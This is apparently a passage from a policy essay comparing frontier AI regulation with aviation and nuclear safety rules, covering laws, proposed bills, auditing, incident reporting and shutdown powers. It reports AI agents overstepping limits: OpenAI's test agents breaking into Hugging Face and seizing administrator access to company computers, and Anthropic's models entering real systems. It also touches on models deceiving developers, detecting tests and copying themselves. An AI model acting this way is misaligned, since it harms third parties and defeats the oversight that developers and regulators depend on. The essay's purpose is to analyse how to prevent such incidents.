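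Companies often publish information about incidents late and with little detail. Manifold Security, which sells protection against misbehaving agents, had listed 59 public incidents by 30 October. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. Manifold benefits if customers worry about this, but the delays are easy to check from public dates.

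### An investigation on the company's terms

METR's investigation was the closest thing AI has had to an NTSB inquiry. OpenAI set a good precedent by giving the investigators about 1,300 records of what agents did, including their unedited reasoning, and METR set another by taking no payment.

But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. According to the full report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), which has the same title as Greenblatt's summary, they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They could study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or its planned changes would work. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that this period excluded most of the two months over which the behaviour developed. Under similar limits, the NTSB could have described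 the TWA 800 explosion but not investigated why the fuel tank was full of flammable vapour.

The investigators also had far too much text to read in the time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. This was like checking a suspect sensor against another from the same faulty batch, which an air crash investigator would not do. They didn't notice the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own account of what they were doing.

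METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and examine their training data. Air crash investigators can't repeat a fatal flight with the same crew, but these researchers could give the same model the same task a thousand times, change one detail and see whether it still misbehaved.

### The case for aviation

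Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, argued on 17 September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation. Thousands of rules govern how companies build and service aircraft, run airports and train staff. She wrote that without these rules, passengers and crew would not board, and the industry would never have grown. On this view, safety rules help AI companies, because people won't depend on a technology they don't trust.

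In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, calls the learning culture of aviation's no-blame investigations "particularly relevant to AI". The events of July support him. Anthropic reviewed its records and described its own mistakes in some detail, and it might have been less willing to do so if every admission had brought a penalty.

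The argument about trust is weaker for the largest harms. A passenger who distrusts an airline can choose not to fly, but Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test and had no chance to refuse. People can also trust a product for everyday work while its developer takes risks with the next one.

Shahidi doesn't want AI to repeat aviation's history. He wants rigorous testing before companies deploy high-risk systems, and says they should not "wait for a catastrophe to build the safety architecture". So even the case for aviation as a model includes a good deal of analysis before deployment.

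### The case for reactors

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. After leaving, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), a method he thinks is becoming too dangerous as the models improve. He thinks frontier developers should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake doesn't lead to disaster. He expects a major loss of control to do much more harm than a single nuclear meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

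This is the argument from the worst accident, made by someone who has seen how a developer works. Its main strength is that nobody has to predict exactly how a model will fail. Like a containment building, a computer with no physical connection to the internet is useful whatever goes wrong. Using one would have prevented the Anthropic breaches, even if nobody understood why the models behaved as they did.

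Robinson also wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to the Bloomberg report in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. The nuclear industry has never achieved that, and it understands its machines much better than AI developers understand theirs. His call for layers is more convincing than his call for perfection, provided the layers are independent, which they may not be if a developer uses one copy of a model to watch another.

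In an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, David Victor of the University of California, San Diego, points to the peer inspections that nuclear companies began after Three Mile Island. As in nuclear power, each AI developer's prospects may be coming to depend on the industry's worst performer, but AI developers compete for the same customers and could gain from a rival's accident.

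Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology for years, though mostly for purposes other than domestic safety regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern the atomic bomb, arms races or treaties. The works on domestic safety regulation are fairly new, and several also draw on aviation. They express optimism that governments can adapt existing methods to AI.

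Hatz found wide agreement about the differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which is harder to monitor than uranium, and it changes quickly. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. People also don't share a view of AI's dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Her main conclusion is that the comparison can still be useful. It provides concepts for thinking about rival powers and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

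That is a modest standard, because an analogy can help people think and still lead a regulator to adopt a rule that doesn't work. Hatz also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her review is a better guide to how people use the comparison than to whether it is right.

### Nuclear standards without the extinction argument

Heidy Khlaaf, who has worked on the safety of nuclear plants, thinks AI developers should have to meet the standard of evidence that nuclear regulators already demand. Her 2023 *Time* article, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, criticises those who instead compare AI to nuclear weapons and warn of human extinction, which she considers speculative.

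That standard applies to a particular system in a particular use. In a paper for the security company Trail of Bits the same year, Khlaaf proposed that assessors first define the conditions in which an AI system should work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and then judge its risks under those conditions. A model might be safe enough for summarising letters but not for advising on drug doses, so a claim that it is safe in general would mean very little.

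This position is attractive because a government could act on it without deciding who is right about extinction. A hospital needs to know whether its software works, whatever anyone believes about an AI takeover. The position would also make things harder for a company that talks about distant dangers while selling a product with ordinary faults.

Khlaaf's approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no customers. The approach can still cover that model if regulators treat testing as a use. In a safety case for its tests, OpenAI would have had to explain what kept the agents isolated, what would happen if that isolation failed, and who would notice, none of which depends on a theory of superintelligence.

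### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI needs such an exceptional comparison. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New models may appear every few months, but there is time to learn because hospitals, banks and factories take years to reorganise their work around them, and move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

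Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A capable model does limited damage if it can't move money or run machinery without approval, and engineers already know how to restrict and monitor software. They therefore prefer resilience, much as Wildavsky did. They would strengthen the defences around AI, such as computer security and public health, instead of restricting it to a few companies. A policy designed to prevent an AI takeover could make things worse by concentrating power in those companies.

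This is a serious argument, and parts of the 2026 record support it. Anthropic's models got into real systems through weak passwords and other well-known faults that the systems' owners could have fixed. Nobody died, and both developers have since tightened their controls.

But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's agents also had power that nobody had given them. Slow adoption can't protect people from systems that reach them without being adopted. Hugging Face had never adopted the model that led the attack, and OpenAI had no plans to release it.

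## What AI rules take from aviation and nuclear regulation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test that no regulator had approved, because no law required approval. Laws on frontier AI so far mostly require developers to write down their precautions, publish them and report what goes wrong. Lawmakers and some developers have proposed borrowing much more from aviation and nuclear power, including licences, resident inspectors and shutdown orders. In early December 2026, most of these measures were still voluntary or in draft.

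### The laws so far

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and update it every year. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments (Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*).

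SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Fifty deaths is a low threshold compared with what some researchers fear from AI, and the 2025 collision near Washington killed more people than that. The definition sets no maximum probability for such an incident, so developers must assess these risks but decide for themselves what likelihood is acceptable.

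New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois legislature has passed SB 315. Both have SB 53's main elements of frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, placing extra duties on developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that fail to meet their duties under the Act.

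| Tool | Where it comes from | Closest thing in AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Both industries | Reports before release, but no approval |
| Numerical risk limit | Both industries | None in law |
| Safety case | British nuclear licensing | Model reports under the EU code |
| Defences that work after a failure | Mainly nuclear | Developers' own safeguards |
| On-site inspectors | Nuclear | Embedded evaluators, voluntary |
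| Peer review | Nuclear (INPO) | None |
| Protected reporting of mistakes | Aviation (NASA's scheme) | None |
| Independent investigation | Aviation (NTSB) | METR's inquiry, on OpenAI's terms |
| Power to halt | Both industries | In force in the EU, proposed in California and Congress |

### Why approval is hard to copy

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter is best known for his work on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that a simple version of approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly. Under approval regulation, a company must carry out certain experiments, and the government bases its licensing decision partly on the results.

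One difficulty is defining the product, because a drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval. Drug trials also measure harms that doctors know how to look for, whereas nobody can list all the ways a model might do harm or say how likely each one is. Harm from AI can spread to people who never used it, so a trial on willing users would miss some of the danger. Finally, several companies may share responsibility for one product, because one trains the model, another runs it and a third sells a service based on it.

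Aviation regulators have difficulty deciding whether a change is substantial when a manufacturer modifies an old design, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would similarly give a new under secretary at the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for when a change to an AI model is substantial, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

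Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval later. They think regulators could learn from milder rules first, and that better tests would remove some of the difficulties. A 2025 Senate bill follows roughly that order. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the government would first run a testing programme, then use the results to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements.

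Others want to start with the strictest control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including speeding up AI research and getting into secured computers without permission; OpenAI's agents had already done the latter. Representative Ro Khanna plans a related bill that would create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems and ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

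These bills resemble the funding ban on dangerous pathogen research and share its main weakness, because work that stops in one country may continue in another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this as one reason to reject a pause.

Amodei's own proposal, published on 30 November, would require developers to assess risks before they train a frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block training or use if the risk to society was unacceptable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Checks before training and internal use fit the July attack better than a licence for finished products would, because the model that led the attack was not on sale.

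### Limits on risk

A regulator that can refuse permission needs some idea of how much risk is too much. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the hazard categories for American nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels. Government scientists would have six months to set the levels and decide which safeguards each one needs. But nuclear hazard categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building contains, which inspectors can measure. In AI, the easiest quantity to measure is the computing used for training, which is a poor guide to danger.

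*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit. A compute threshold can identify models that need a closer look. A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do unless the developer adds safeguards. A risk threshold sets the acceptable probability of a given harm, as the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure does. British nuclear regulators use two risk thresholds. They consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

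Risk thresholds are the most principled kind of threshold because they directly limit the risk people care about. They also make it harder for a company to wait until it has seen the results to decide what risk is acceptable. But they are only as reliable as the risk estimates that companies compare with them.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. It estimates that two groups a year will try to use the model for this, that the model's help would raise each group's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and that its safeguards will miss one group in 100:

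2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 per year

That is ten times the limit, so the developer would need safeguards that miss only one group in 1,000. But nobody knows how many groups will try. If it is one every ten years, the answer changes to

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 per year

and the original safeguards are good enough. If ten groups try each year, the risk is 1 in 200, which is 50 times the limit. A developer that wants to release the model can choose the lowest of these guesses, and a regulator would have trouble proving it wrong. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may reward artificially low estimates in this way.

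They therefore recommend using the two kinds of threshold together. A company should decide how much risk is acceptable, estimate which abilities would raise the risk above that level, and then base its decisions mostly on tests for those abilities. Biologists can test whether a model helps a beginner carry out a difficult laboratory procedure, even if they can't say how many terrorists will seek that help. The NRC also uses its safety goals indirectly, to judge its own rules rather than to license each plant.

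This is sensible advice, but it depends on reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a proposed federal framework on the grounds that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement or even the ability to help with weapons. The framework would leave a government centre to develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it is supposed to evaluate. Models that can detect tests make the problem worse, because a capability threshold is useful only if testing reveals what a model can do.

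### A safety case without a number

A safety case doesn't depend so heavily on a single estimate. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break one down into four parts:

- objectives, which state what "safe enough" means
- arguments that the system meets them
- evidence for the arguments
- the scope, meaning the conditions in which all of this holds

The reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why following the framework makes the system safe.

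Buhl and colleagues give an example objective that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 1 in 10 million per year. This is 100 times stricter than the British limit for industrial sites, when that limit is extended to 1,000 deaths, and 100 times looser than the old Dutch limit. By the rule of three, one system would have to run for 30 million years without such an event to show that it meets the objective.

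To avoid this problem, the developer in the example argues that the model couldn't cause such harm even if someone wanted it to. The developer asks experts which abilities the harm would require, tests the model for them, and brings in outsiders to try to prove the tests wrong. A reviewer can challenge any of these steps without knowing the final probability. The same argument would also work if the objective were only that the model lacks those abilities.

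The scope also makes the product easier to define. In the example, the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. If the model goes beyond that margin, the safety case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

But a developer can't argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability once the model has that ability. After the incidents of 2026, no developer could credibly claim that its newest models can't break into computers. It would have to argue that its safeguards are strong enough or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and Buhl and colleagues think both arguments need much more research. They also acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can create false confidence, which the Nimrod gives us good reason to take seriously. They find little evidence either way on whether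 safety cases work.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring safety cases. A developer that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, though the developer sets its own criteria for that. SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, but the summary may not explain why the findings mean the model is safe.

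### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone independent has to check the evidence, and Anthropic has volunteered to let outsiders do so. Amodei says evaluators embedded at the company have started work. They are meant to have access to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and to publish their findings with limited restrictions (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*). The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 encourages similar steps but isn't legally binding.

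Like the NRC's resident inspectors, the evaluators work on site, but they are there at the company's invitation, which it can withdraw. A utility can't ask a resident inspector to leave. The hazard-scale proposal would close this gap by placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models.

Most other proposals rely on private auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers because the auditors want to keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The same article covers recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November, under which the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence.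 The state would also consider choosing each company's auditor. One recent California law already sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, and another creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Assigning auditors is probably the most useful of these ideas. The FAA became less reliable at judging people after manufacturers began to choose who approved designs on its behalf. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October, would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). That prevents direct bribery, but an evaluator would still know that it could lose next year's contract if its report was harsh.

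### An INPO for AI

David Victor wants the companies to inspect each other, as nuclear operators do through INPO. Writing in the Los Angeles Times, he separates two jobs that people tend to combine when they call for regulation. One is to learn about new risks and teach companies to avoid them, which INPO does. The other is to impose rules and punish those who break them. He thinks Anthropic's evaluators could do some of the first job, but that they lack the independence INPO has. (Victor sits on INPO's advisory board.)

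He accepts that AI companies couldn't copy INPO exactly, because they would hesitate to lend their best engineers to an inspection team or let a rival's engineers see their secrets. He suggests that a new organisation could instead hire engineers who worry about AI's dangers and pay them well enough to stay. It could start with a few large developers in the United States and expand later. The companies would probably need some protection from competition law, and Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

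The greater difficulty is dealing with a company that ignores its inspectors. INPO's private criticism of Peach Bottom achieved little until the NRC closed the plant, and no American agency has comparable power over AI developers. Victor says AI's biggest problem may be that the government no longer seems able to intervene credibly. He concludes that the companies will have to build the organisation themselves. They could, and it would probably learn useful things, but the company with the worst practices would have the most to gain by staying out.

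### What companies must report

AI laws have copied incident reporting more readily than any other part of aviation's system. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's expert panel would shorten the state's 15-day limit to 48 hours.

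How a law defines an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report. If a law leaves out most harmless incidents, regulators will miss lessons they could have learned before anyone was hurt.

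A newer bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

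The definition could also easily be too broad. If developers had to report every time an agent ignored an instruction, the important cases would be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology says there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident. One option would be to copy aviation, with compulsory reports for a short list of events and a voluntary scheme for everything else.

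AI rules mostly lack a voluntary reporting scheme like NASA's. SB 53 protects certain employees who report that their company is creating a catastrophic danger, and the California panel would extend this to contractors and former employees. These protections help people who want to expose an employer, whereas NASA's scheme mainly helps people who want to admit their own mistakes. An AI version would help, for example, an engineer who accidentally gave a test computer internet access. A bill sponsored by Representative Deborah Ross would make it easier to voluntarily report and track flaws in AI systems, but Congress has not passed it.

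### Who investigates

No AI law creates an equivalent of the NTSB. In November 2026, more than two dozen House members formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus may be useful when Congress needs a quick briefing, but it has no legal power to demand records and no laboratory to rerun a model.

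In the week of the California recommendations, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Victims need a way to hold developers liable, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents. But engineers have good reason to say little in a lawsuit, and AI has no equivalent of aviation's separate safety investigations, in which people can speak more freely.

The California panel would require the Office of Emergency Services to investigate after every emergency shutdown and update its safety guidance (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). An agency that ordered a shutdown would then judge whether the state was right to order it, and incidents that ended without an order would not be investigated. It would be better for a separate body to investigate and to choose its own cases.

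### Defences that work after a failure

AI laws barely address defence in depth, although SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would direct the government's standards agency to write guidance on using AI agents securely, with several levels of protection. Lieu's bill and the California panel would both require developers to be able to shut down their own models. Developers can't take that ability for granted, since in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's computers before anyone noticed.

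A shutdown switch is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights or the model has copied itself elsewhere. The earlier barriers therefore matter more, and Anthropic has strengthened some of its own. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. To improve security and the model's behaviour, it also postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

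Anthropic is also testing a 14-day delay between when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier and when it uses that model for research on making its successors more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets the delay at 60 to 90 days and lets the authorities extend it. Anthropic's own delay could also grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

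This has no exact counterpart in aviation or nuclear rules, but it would restore a little of the time between designs that, on Downer's account, helped make airliners reliable. Fourteen days is short, given that OpenAI had about six weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face attack and still didn't understand what they meant. Even 90 days would help only if people spent them examining the model.

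### The power to halt

The FAA can ground an aircraft and the NRC can close a reactor. The table compares similar powers over AI.

| Who could act | When | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | When it finds this necessary and appropriate | In force |
| California officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Recommendation |
| Commerce Secretary, under the FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Bill |
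| Homeland Security Department, under the AI Kill Switch Act | After certain catastrophic incidents | Bill |
| A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks, under Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Private draft |
| Federal government, under the SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Outline |

Most American versions of the emergency power require imminent danger. The FAA can act much earlier by issuing an airworthiness directive. After the Lion Air crash, few officials would have called another crash imminent, but a grounding then would have saved the most lives. An AI regulator with only an emergency power would have to wait for overwhelming evidence, and by then it might no longer be able to control the model.

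A directive also doesn't have to ground the aircraft. Similarly, the California panel wants officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model instead of suspending it. Milder orders matter because a regulator whose only option is to shut down a product with millions of users will hesitate to do so.

Anthropic's draft gives the government the narrowest power to halt a model. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, only a federal judge in Washington could order one, and no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns, and said it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules.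 In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he added that limiting these powers might make sense if a president could use them against a company he disliked.

Anthropic has reason for that concern. CNA reports that the federal government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, a few months after the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon. But a judge doesn't have to approve an order before it takes effect. Under the California proposal, an order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to lift it. This protects the public during the most critical hours and still gives the company a remedy. A judge could make the wrong decision either way, but a few days offline would usually do much less harm than a catastrophe.

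Penalties also have to be large enough to deter defiance. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It applies to systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so at the maximum fine, a company with a system at that threshold would lose the system's annual revenue in 25 days. A much larger developer could afford to defy the order for longer, although it would presumably worry about its customers too.

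### What might become law

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, but President Trump opposes binding rules on AI and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

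Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and shutdown powers might win majorities that large. A strong standalone law would be much harder to pass. If he is right, Congress would adopt reporting and emergency powers before approval requirements or risk limits. The resulting system would resemble aviation's more than nuclear power's, but it would still lack an equivalent of the NTSB.

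Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, to require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published only an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Lieu hopes to pass his shutdown bill before the new Congress meets in January.

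The proposals also differ on what states could require. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting duties, and Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI outline would both let states be stricter. Amodei took the same position on 30 November, six weeks after his company's draft became public.

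Letting states go further makes sense while nobody knows which rules work. Aviation needs uniform rules because the same aircraft crosses borders every day. Software crosses borders too, but AI regulators don't have the decades of accidents that shaped aviation's rules. California can already require things that Congress can't yet agree on, and other states can copy whatever succeeds. But a state can gain only limited experience with dangers that are mostly national. From 7 December, California's legislators could introduce bills based on the panel's recommendations, but until they pass one, the state has no power to order a shutdown.
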